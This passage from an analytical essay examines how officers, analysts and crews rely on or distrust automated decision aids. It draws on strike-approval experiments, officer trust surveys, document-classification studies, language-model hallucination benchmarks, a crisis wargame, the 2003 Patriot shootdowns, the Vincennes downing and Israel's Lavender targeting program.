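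Another reader on Schneier on Security, who describes having worked with intelligence analysts, points out that an officer shown three pieces of source data can check whether they support the strike but cannot tell what the system has left out. If the software selects the supporting evidence as well as the target, the same omission may make its recommendation wrong and its explanation convincing.

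According to a summary of the paper, people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative political views. Technological literacy was related to participants' certainty about their decisions. These are correlations, and they concern approval in general, not the difference in approval between strikes proposed by AI and by analysts.

An officer's desire for revenge can distort measures of over-reliance. A vengeful officer who approves almost any strike will approve many wrong proposals from both the AI and the analysts. In signal detection theory, this officer has a low criterion for striking. Under the outcome definition, each approval of a wrong AI proposal would count as over-reliance on the aid, although the officer might have approved the same strike without any software. The Israeli design guards against this mistake by comparing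 approvals across the two sources.

### A survey and an operations room

The replica interface makes these experiments more realistic than most, but the researchers describe the project as an "experimental survey", and its participants knew that no one would die. Press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people as targets in Gaza, describe officers approving some targets in about 20 seconds. People with time to think about a few unusual cases may behave differently from people working through a long queue, especially those who have already seen the system be right many times.

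Participants may also have behaved differently because researchers were watching, as a third reader of the blog suggests. They were watched whether a proposal came from the AI or a human analyst, so observation alone would not create a gap between the two. But public criticism of targeting in Gaza has focused on officers who rubber-stamp a machine's suggestions, and participants who knew this had a reason to appear especially careful with the AI's proposals.

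Even if the aversion is just as strong in wartime, it may do little to limit the number of strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. At the illustrative approval rates of 90% for human proposals and 80% for AI proposals, officers would approve 90 strikes a year from the human-led process and 14,600 from the AI system, about 160 times as many.

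Shereshevsky considers this increase in scale a more profound risk than deference, though he bases that view on theory, not the experiments. He and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have often held back from lawful attacks partly because they could not find or strike every target, and that software removes this limit. Their concern would remain even if every target were genuine and every officer relied on the system exactly as much as its accuracy warranted.

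He also calls the experiments "a single study with clear limitations". He thinks that legal and ethical scholars have too often assumed without evidence that officers will defer to AI, and that researchers should now look for the conditions under which reliance rises or falls. The experiments support that criticism well, but they give much less support to the opposite assumption, that officers will generally be sceptical enough.

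### Trust ratings from senior American officers

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. The US military will choose its future generals and admirals from officers like these. He asked them how much they trust AI but did not ask them to approve anything.

He used a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people rate several descriptions while the researcher randomly varies many features at once. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied in nine respects:

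- the platform, purpose, precision and autonomy of the technology;
- the number of civilians killed, the number of friendly soldiers saved and the contribution to the mission;
- the regulations that applied, and which other country had adopted the technology.

Officers rated their trust in each from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

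Because the features vary randomly, descriptions with maximum precision have, on average, the same mix of other features as descriptions with moderate precision, so any difference in their average ratings should come from precision. The average rating was 0.70 for maximum precision and 0.59 for moderate precision. Researchers call this difference of 0.11 the average marginal component effect. One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, so the most precise systems were rated a little under half a step higher.

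| Change in the description | Effect on average trust |
|---|---|
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From partial human control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| From the fewest to the most civilian deaths | −0.31 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Neither the platform nor the identity of the other country using the technology made a meaningful difference. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but ratings under international and American regulation were almost identical, at 0.67 and 0.66, which suggests that the officers cared more about whether rules existed than about who wrote them.

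Officers' average trust ratings were close to neutral, although Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, fully autonomous systems scored 0.59 and the systems that killed the most civilians scored 0.47. The experiment is good at showing which features raise or lower trust, but the overall level is harder to interpret, because no one can say whether 0.59 is too high without knowing how well the system performs.

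The descriptions also stated how many civilians had died and how much the technology had helped the mission. Officers deciding whether to use a real decision aid would not yet have this information. An officer who gives a low rating to a system that killed more than a thousand civilians may be condemning that result.

The descriptions that officers read also don't match the paper's subject, AI that advises leaders on strategy. They describe an army technology on a ground, air or space platform, for purposes such as strikes or relaying communications. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another. But he also cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, which is a reason to doubt that they do. He suggests that researchers who disagree repeat the survey with scenarios explicitly about strategy.

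### Stated trust and conduct

In a related survey, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Rob Sparrow examined the common assumption that junior personnel, including cadets training to be officers, will trust AI in future wars. Lushenko cites their work as showing that service members do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely and care whether the use of AI complies with domestic and international law. The senior officers gave similar answers, so there is little sign of a generational divide on these points.

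Both surveys measure the trust people report, not what they do when a system gives them advice. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which combines attitude and conduct. The officers he surveyed rated descriptions and made no such decision. Their ratings are closer to the definition in his article for the Modern War Institute, where trust means believing that a new capability will perform as expected.

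The officers' ratings were fairly consistent. When Lushenko showed them the same description before and after the other nine, their answers agreed 87% of the time. But even consistent attitudes may not predict behaviour. The US Army aviators' stated trust, for example, did not predict how much they used automation. Dobos and colleagues cite the limits of surveys as a reason for using simulations, which let them record what trainees chose to do.

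Officers' use of a system may not match their trust in it. An officer may use a system they distrust because a commander has ordered it, because there is no time to check, or because nothing else is available. They may also reject advice from a system they trust because the rules require a second source. Lushenko recognises some of this, noting that senior officers may have no choice about adopting AI and that people may express trust because their leaders or colleagues expect it.

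For this reason, his results cannot support one of his broader claims, that they contradict scholars who believe service members defer uncritically to machines. That belief is about conduct, and people who defer in practice may sincerely describe themselves as sceptical. The Israeli experiments come closer to testing it because participants had to approve or reject particular strikes, although the strikes were hypothetical.

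One of Lushenko's respondents wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision." An officer who holds that view and makes every final decision personally can still approve everything the system proposes.

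## Analysts working with algorithmic suggestions and language models

An officer who approves a strike usually works from material that analysts have already read, sorted and summarised. Analysts also use decision aids for this work, so a software error they accept can reach the officer as ordinary intelligence. Some of their tasks require choosing between two labels, which researchers can score much like the aircraft task. Others are open questions, a few of which have no correct answer.

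### Suggested labels for secret documents

Derivative classifiers are technical experts who decide how secret a document is by comparing it with an official guide. Their work resembles intelligence analysis because they read a growing volume of specialised text and a single mistake can release a secret. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) describes two experiments with derivative classifiers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

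In the first, 14 participants each read 24 paragraph-length excerpts about one weapon system, 16 of them classified and eight unclassified. Software suggested the right label for half of the excerpts, the wrong label for a quarter and no label for the rest, so two-thirds of its suggestions were right. Some suggestions came from a machine-learning program that scored the text based on terms typical of classified documents, and others came from a program that matched the text against rules in the guide.

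Participants were best at telling classified from unclassified excerpts, as measured by d′, when the suggestions were right, less good without suggestions, and worst when the suggestions were wrong. All three differences were statistically significant. As with the camouflaged-soldier slides, this pattern shows only that the advice had some influence. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of excerpt, but copies the suggestion on one excerpt in five, would have a d′ of about 1.3 without suggestions, 1.7 with right ones and 0.5 with wrong ones, even though their own judgment is equally accurate in all three conditions.

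With two right labels for every wrong one, copying would lower this reviewer's overall accuracy from 75% to about 73%. A reviewer who was right only 60% of the time would become more accurate by copying. Stites and colleagues withhold the participants' actual accuracy for security reasons, so readers cannot tell which case applies, or whether anyone over-relied under the calibration definition.

On classified excerpts, accuracy changed significantly only when the machine-learning program wrongly suggested "unclassified". It then fell by 25% relative to the baseline without suggestions, for example from 80% to 60%. The same wrong suggestion from the rule-based program had no significant effect. The rule-based program displayed only its suggestion, while the machine-learning program also listed terms, highlighted them in the text and gave a score. Stites and colleagues conclude that reviewers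 were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it came with more information.

If that is right, it is relevant to the Israeli experiments, in which extra source data reduced officers' aversion to AI. But the evidence is weak. The two programs differed in other ways besides the amount of explanation, and the researchers report comparing each program with the baseline, not with the other. If they divided the wrong suggestions evenly, each participant saw only two of the harmful kind, for a total of 28 decisions. The reported test corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017, while a standard correction for six comparisons with the baseline would require 0.008 or lower.

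When the software wrongly labelled an unclassified excerpt as classified, it mainly slowed participants down. Those who still correctly called the excerpt unclassified took longer, probably because they reread it. Such caution is reasonable when releasing a secret is much worse than withholding a harmless paragraph.

The second experiment was closer to real work but had only seven participants. They read full documents of up to 113 pages alongside an interactive guide. Each person was supposed to read 16 documents and see suggestions from the rule-based program on eight of them. Six of those eight were classified and two were unclassified, and the suggestions were wrong on two of the classified ones. Nobody finished all 16, and one person read only five.

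Correct suggestions doubled reviewers' accuracy on classified documents (95% confidence interval for the increase, 43% to 157%) and cut review time by 42%. Reviewers had to get both the level and the category of secrecy right, and the doubling implies that they often got at least one wrong without help. With wrong suggestions, accuracy was 14% above the baseline, but the interval ran from −85% to 113%, so even a severe loss of accuracy could have gone undetected. The correct and wrong suggestions were also for different documents, which may have differed in difficulty.

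In earlier experiments that Stites and colleagues cite, people also screened baggage and found objects in overhead imagery more accurately or efficiently when an aid gave them accurate information.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the second experiment were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they rejected one. This comparison rests on at most 14 decisions, because each of the seven participants saw no more than two wrong suggestions, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They suggest that reviewers may struggle to notice errors when a model rarely makes them. That may be true, but the experiment did not test it, since a third of the suggestions on classified documents were wrong.

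Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern. In the first example of 1,000 aircraft, the operator and the aid are right in 96% of the cases where they agree, but the operator is right in only 25% of the cases where they disagree. A perfectly calibrated operator should therefore be much more confident when agreeing with the aid than when overruling it. This includes the 25 cases where both are wrong, because the operator can't distinguish them from other agreements.

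Reviewers may be reasoning well even if they are more confident when they share the software's mistake than when they correctly disagree with it. But a supervisor who uses their confidence to decide which documents need a second look would send the correct objections for review and release the documents that both the software and the reviewer had misjudged. Rechecking a random sample of the cases where they agreed would catch some of these errors.

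The experiment also cannot show that the suggestions raised anyone's confidence. Participants saw the suggestion together with the document, so they gave no answer before seeing it. Some who accepted a wrong suggestion may have thought the document was plainly unclassified from the start. Asking for an answer and a confidence rating before showing the suggestion would show whether it changed either one.

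### How often language models guess

Testers can measure a document-labelling program's reliability by counting its correct labels. A single figure is less informative for a language model, because analysts can ask it about almost anything and its reliability varies with the question.

*Why language models hallucinate* proves that the statistical objective used in a model's initial training would lead it to generate some errors even if the training text contained none. The argument is that producing a valid answer is in a sense harder than judging whether a given answer is valid, because the model must implicitly judge every candidate. Exceptions, such as a model that always answers "I don't know", are of little use to an analyst.

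False answers can also look as precise as true ones. One example question in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, asks for the heating value of coal coke. The correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. If a model answers "28.0", a reader can't tell from the wording that it is wrong.

The original test had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answered without search tools or documents, under instructions to answer only if confident because no answer was better than a wrong one. Another model then graded each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. What Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate is

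incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one, but it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. At a rate of 59%, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly gives about 12 wrong answers, while one that answers only 40 correctly gives about 35.

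Two of Google's models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) lists rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the two lowest of any model at the time, and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, on the leaderboard for the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Readers can use these figures to work out roughly what each model does with 100 questions.

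| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or no answer | Hallucination rate | Correct share of correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |

Fable answers the most questions correctly, but an answer from Argon is more likely to be right. Which is the better adviser depends on how harmful a mistake is. The net score counts a wrong answer as being as bad as a right one is good, which gives Fable 67 and Argon 46. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable scores about −29 and Argon about 29. Argon scores higher once a wrong answer is roughly three times as bad as a right one is good.

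When a model declines to answer a question instead of guessing, the analyst also learns where to look more closely. The operator who knew which radar returns were blurred had the same kind of advantage.

None of these percentages can serve as r for an analyst's own work. The test does not cover intelligence questions, and its authors chose questions difficult enough that only an expert would know the answers. It also measures recall from memory, which is a different task from summarising a report that an analyst supplies. Rankings vary by subject even within the test. In the 2025 results, the leading models in its six subject areas came from three different companies.

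### A reliability figure that expires

Reliability also varies between versions of a model and with its settings. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on the older set of questions fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the newer questions, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort.

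Figures from different tests can differ even more. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. Artificial Analysis published a figure of 51% within days. The two presumably measured different things, since chance would hardly explain so large a gap. An analyst's opinion of the model could depend heavily on which figure they saw.

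Telling users how reliable a system is has been one of the more successful remedies for over-reliance, but it is harder to do with language models. In the Canadian experiments with a rifle-mounted identification device, participants who were told the system's true reliability relied on it appropriately. To give analysts the same information about a language model, an agency would have to test the model on the agency's own kinds of question and repeat the test after every update. Experience may also mislead analysts, because someone who has spent months learning when one version fails may apply those lessons to a version that fails in different cases.

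### When both answers can be wrong

The earlier arithmetic assumed two possible answers, so whenever the person and the aid disagreed, one of them was right. With open questions, both can be wrong when they disagree. Suppose an analyst who is right 75% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time answer 1,000 such questions. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that they never give the same wrong answer. They agree on 675 questions and are right on all of them. Of the 325 disagreements, the model is right in 225, the analyst in 75 and neither in 25.

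The model is still the better choice when the analyst has to pick one of the two answers. But it is now right in 69% of disagreements instead of 75%, and there is some value in looking for a third answer. Agreement is now stronger evidence, because a shared mistake would require both to choose the same wrong answer. This advantage is lost if the analyst and the model both relied on the same false report.

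Summaries raise a different problem because they contain many statements. If each statement is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-statement summary is entirely right only about 60% of the time. An analyst who corrects one error and overlooks another has both rejected and followed the model's advice. A switching rate cannot describe this, so researchers would have to score each statement separately.

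### Experts and language models in a wargame

For some questions, researchers cannot score the answers. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with three OpenAI models in a simulated crisis. The newest model was GPT-4o, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as evidence of what language models recommend, but the problem of how to judge such recommendations remains.

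The experts played in 48 teams as advisers to the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, then chose what to do next. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, its crew's training and whether China then sought to escalate. Each model played the same game 80 times per configuration, simulating a whole team's discussion and choices.

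GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. "About as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 18 percentage points for an action that half the teams choose. A model could therefore choose such an action 15 points more often than the experts and still count as matching them.

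Counting matches also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts most often, yet it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. But all three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon.

Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no action, including doing nothing, was the best one. When a model and the experts disagree, therefore, no one can identify an error by either, and r is undefined for the model, as is h for the experts. Using agreement with experts as a substitute for accuracy assumes that the experts are right, but they could share a mistake with a model trained on the writing of people like them.

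GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included the president's priorities in the briefing. They call this a dangerous tendency to turn a stand-off into open conflict. But the president ranked protecting American lives above avoiding escalation, so someone who expected the vessels to attack could defend the same choice. The disagreement is about how likely an attack is and how to weigh the two risks, and the game doesn't provide a correct answer to either question.

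The models made more aggressive choices when they simulated a team's discussion first than when they stated the team's decision directly. An officer could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis depending on the software's setup. The simulated players rarely disagreed or responded to one another, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony", so the discussions had little of the exchange that can give people good reasons to change their minds.

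The models' choices also did not change significantly when the instructions described every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. This is a clear failure if the models are meant to predict how different people would behave. It is much weaker evidence about their quality as advisers, since good advice about a crisis should not depend on the adviser's temperament.

The experts never saw the models' recommendations, so the study did not measure reliance. A follow-up could record each team's first choice, show it a recommendation labelled as coming from a model or from human staff, and count how often teams changed their minds. That would show whether teams preferred one source, which is over-reliance by the comparative definition. Researchers could also check whether teams examined the reasoning behind the recommendation, as the process definition requires. They still could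 not tell whether a team had followed the model more than its accuracy warranted.

Forecasts are easier to judge because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Schoenegger and others in which language-model assistants improved the accuracy of human forecasters. If an analyst gives an event a 40% chance, a model gives it 80%, and the event happens, the model's forecast was closer. Comparing enough forecasts this way shows whether the analyst or the model is more accurate. The same method could test parts of a crisis recommendation, such as the predicted chance that the other side will retaliate after a strike, but not the prediction for an option the president rejected.

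## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Unlike the choices in that wargame, decisions that lead to a military accident can usually be judged right or wrong, because investigators learn what the target was and can often recover what the crew's equipment recorded. Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compare two cases. In 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system destroyed two friendly aircraft, which CSET attributes to too much trust in the machine. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its Aegis combat system was tracking correctly, which CSET describes as a bias against the automation.

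### Patriot's automatic mode

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers a lower and more crowded part of the sky, where objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

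That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. By 2002, according to CSET, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

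### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, got no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

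The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. A missing IFF reply was itself one of the criteria, so the IFF query gave the crew little independent evidence, since the same fault could produce the wrong classification and then appear to confirm it.

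That fault was in the Tornado's transponder, which had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

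According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably the better guide to the whole decision, since it drew on witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder. Hawley mentions his figure only in passing and may be counting a shorter part of the sequence.

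If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the Tornado had been an anti-radiation missile, it would have been aimed at them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules.

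This was a commission error. It is less clear whether it was also automation bias by the process definition, because the crew had little available evidence against the classification, except what they might have learned by waiting.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted an additional check before any launch. Units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley explains that this precaution failed when radar interference created a false ballistic missile track and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the non-existent target and found a US Navy F/A-18,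 which the missile destroyed, killing the pilot.

Calling this over-reliance on advice is a stretch. The director believed the false track enough to get ready, which would be sensible even for a doubtful warning. He either did not know or did not remember that, with these settings, getting ready would also fire the missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley attributes the recommendation to hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

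### Eleven engagements

The 2007 Army report counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. Nine intercepted ballistic missiles and two shot down friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Hawley attributes the mistakes partly to automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. The 18% rate alone doesn't show that the reliance was unwarranted, because that also depends on how harmful it is to shoot down a friendly aircraft compared with missing a missile.

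If nine of 11 targets were genuine, firing at all of them was the better policy unless shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. Commanders feared that the Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads, so one could argue that the ratio was lower than that. Nine of the ten targets that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles were real, while the only one it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. With only ten cases, the true share of genuine targets among those classified as ballistic missiles could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

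The count also covers only the occasions when Patriot fired. The published figures are consistent with Patriot displaying 20 false missiles during the campaign and crews holding fire on 18 of them, which would mean they resisted 90% of its wrong advice. The figures are also consistent with Patriot displaying only two false missiles and crews firing on both, which would mean they resisted none of it.

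Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a very accurate system could have raised many false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights alongside the nine missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, and 69% of its missile warnings would have been right. At one flight in 1,000, it would have raised about 41 false alarms, and only 18% of its warnings would have been right. The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions.

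The evidence of over-reliance is stronger for the Army than for its crews. Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor covered it in training. Crews went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, which was reasonable because the Army had taught them to trust it without question.

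### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

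| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | A steady climb to about 13,000 feet at launch | A descent shortly before the decision to fire |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Up to about 450 knots |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide | Three or four miles off the centre line, which seemed unusual for an airliner |
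| Type of aircraft | No identification of its own | An F-14 |

Summaries often get the last row wrong. Kahn and colleagues, for instance, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the investigation that no one had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Its data were consistent with an airliner, but people chose the label, and they were under standing instructions to start by treating every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

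The F-14 label began with a genuine reading. Soon after take-off, an operator queried the aircraft on a separate IFF display and saw a single Mode II reply. He had set the display to receive replies from the distance of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. The investigators thought the reply could plausibly have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never recorded a Mode II reply for the airliner, and the reply did not recur.

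The false report of a descent is harder to explain. With the aircraft less than 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same figures in front of him but did not check them. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people making the reports. The captain was following the gunboats on the large screens, which could not display current height, so he relied on what his officers told him. Some 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, he decided to fire.

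A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misperceive information that does not fit that expectation. The tapes contain another possible source of confusion. Aegis had briefly tracked the airliner as number 4474 before changing its number to 4131, and a British ship then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Someone on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots, close to the speeds two crew members later remembered for the airliner. This does not explain the reported descent, and the investigators could not reconcile the testimony with the tapes.

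The Pentagon initially adopted the crew's account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had first described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal corridor.

### Did the crew distrust Aegis?

The crew did not use the correct height, but there is little sign that anyone considered the figure and rejected it, as algorithm aversion would imply. Up to about two minutes before launch, the crew were using Aegis's figures in their radio warnings to the aircraft, which suggests that they trusted the system. The warnings gave the aircraft's height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, all close to Aegis's data, so the crew were broadcasting evidence that it was climbing.

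The air-threat officer relied on a colleague's word even though he had a correct instrument. His mistake was closer to that of Skitka's students, who followed an aid's wrong directives with a correct gauge in view, than to aversion. "Aversion" doesn't describe the mistaken F-14 label well either, because that error came partly from accepting one machine reading too readily.

The correct height might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was flying towards the ship, had not answered repeated warnings, and could have attacked even from 13,000 feet. He also doubted that the crew would have acted differently without the F-14 label, since the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, that default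 label and the rules for self-defence mattered more than any misreading of a screen.

### Two services with similar machines

Patriot and Aegis offer a similar range of automation, from manual identification to firing without a human command. CSET argues that the Army and Navy used the automation in opposite ways. The Army preferred automatic operation, drilled crews in routines and encouraged them to trust the system. In the Navy, several qualified officers and sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and makes the people on watch responsible.

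The contrast is useful, but the manual appeared three years after Flight 655, so it is weak evidence of how the Vincennes crew had trained. Its advice is also closer to Patriot's logic than the labels suggest. Under the manual, sailors should assume that a contact is an enemy when time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, so a Navy crew following that rule might have fired on the Tornado too.

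More people were involved on the Vincennes, but their judgements were not independent. The crew heard one another's reports on a shared voice circuit, and Crowe could not tell whether the three others who supported the report of a descent had reached that view on their own. The captain had also moved his most trusted air-defence officer into an advisory post and left a less experienced one as air-warfare coordinator, which Crist thought had removed a double check.

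A few accidents cannot show which service's approach is safer. A comparison would require knowing how many aircraft each service's crews had to identify, under what conditions, and how often the crews were wrong. CSET does not provide these figures, and it acknowledges that both approaches carry risks.

### Separating the operators from the system

In each accident, someone could have acted differently, but earlier decisions about design and doctrine had made the mistake more likely.

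| Accident | What operators might have done | Design | Defaults and doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Waited before firing | Over-broad missile criteria; no cockpit warning of the IFF fault | Training to fire early; permissive self-defence rules |
| F/A-18 | Checked the mode before making launchers ready | A false track; no separate command to fire | Automatic mode kept on after the first accident |
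| Flight 655 | Read the height on the console | No current height on the large screens; an IFF setting that did not follow the aircraft | Tracks from Iran assumed to be hostile |

Officials understood the problem differently and proposed different remedies. Crowe suggested displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which would help a crew that had missed correct data. The British inquiry recommended work on the Tornado's IFF system and closer coordination of airspace. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. This made another friendly shootdown less likely, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to wait for permission.

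The Army later trained crews to question Patriot's classifications. Yet when it tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley found that friendly shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. The test crews were poorly prepared, so the results may exaggerate the problem. But the results are stronger evidence of a pattern than either accident alone, because different people were making similar mistakes with the same system.

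## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Most of the public evidence about the AI tools that Israel has used in Gaza and the United States has used against Iran comes from unnamed officers and officials who spoke to journalists. Investigators of the Patriot and Vincennes accidents could also check what crews remembered against what their equipment had recorded.

### What officers said about Lavender

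Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, described an Israeli program that marks people as possible targets. He wrote the investigation for Local Call and +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and relied mainly on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to them, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The score depended on how closely a person resembled known members, for example in their phone contacts. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. The list peaked at about 37,000 names, most of them supposedly junior members.

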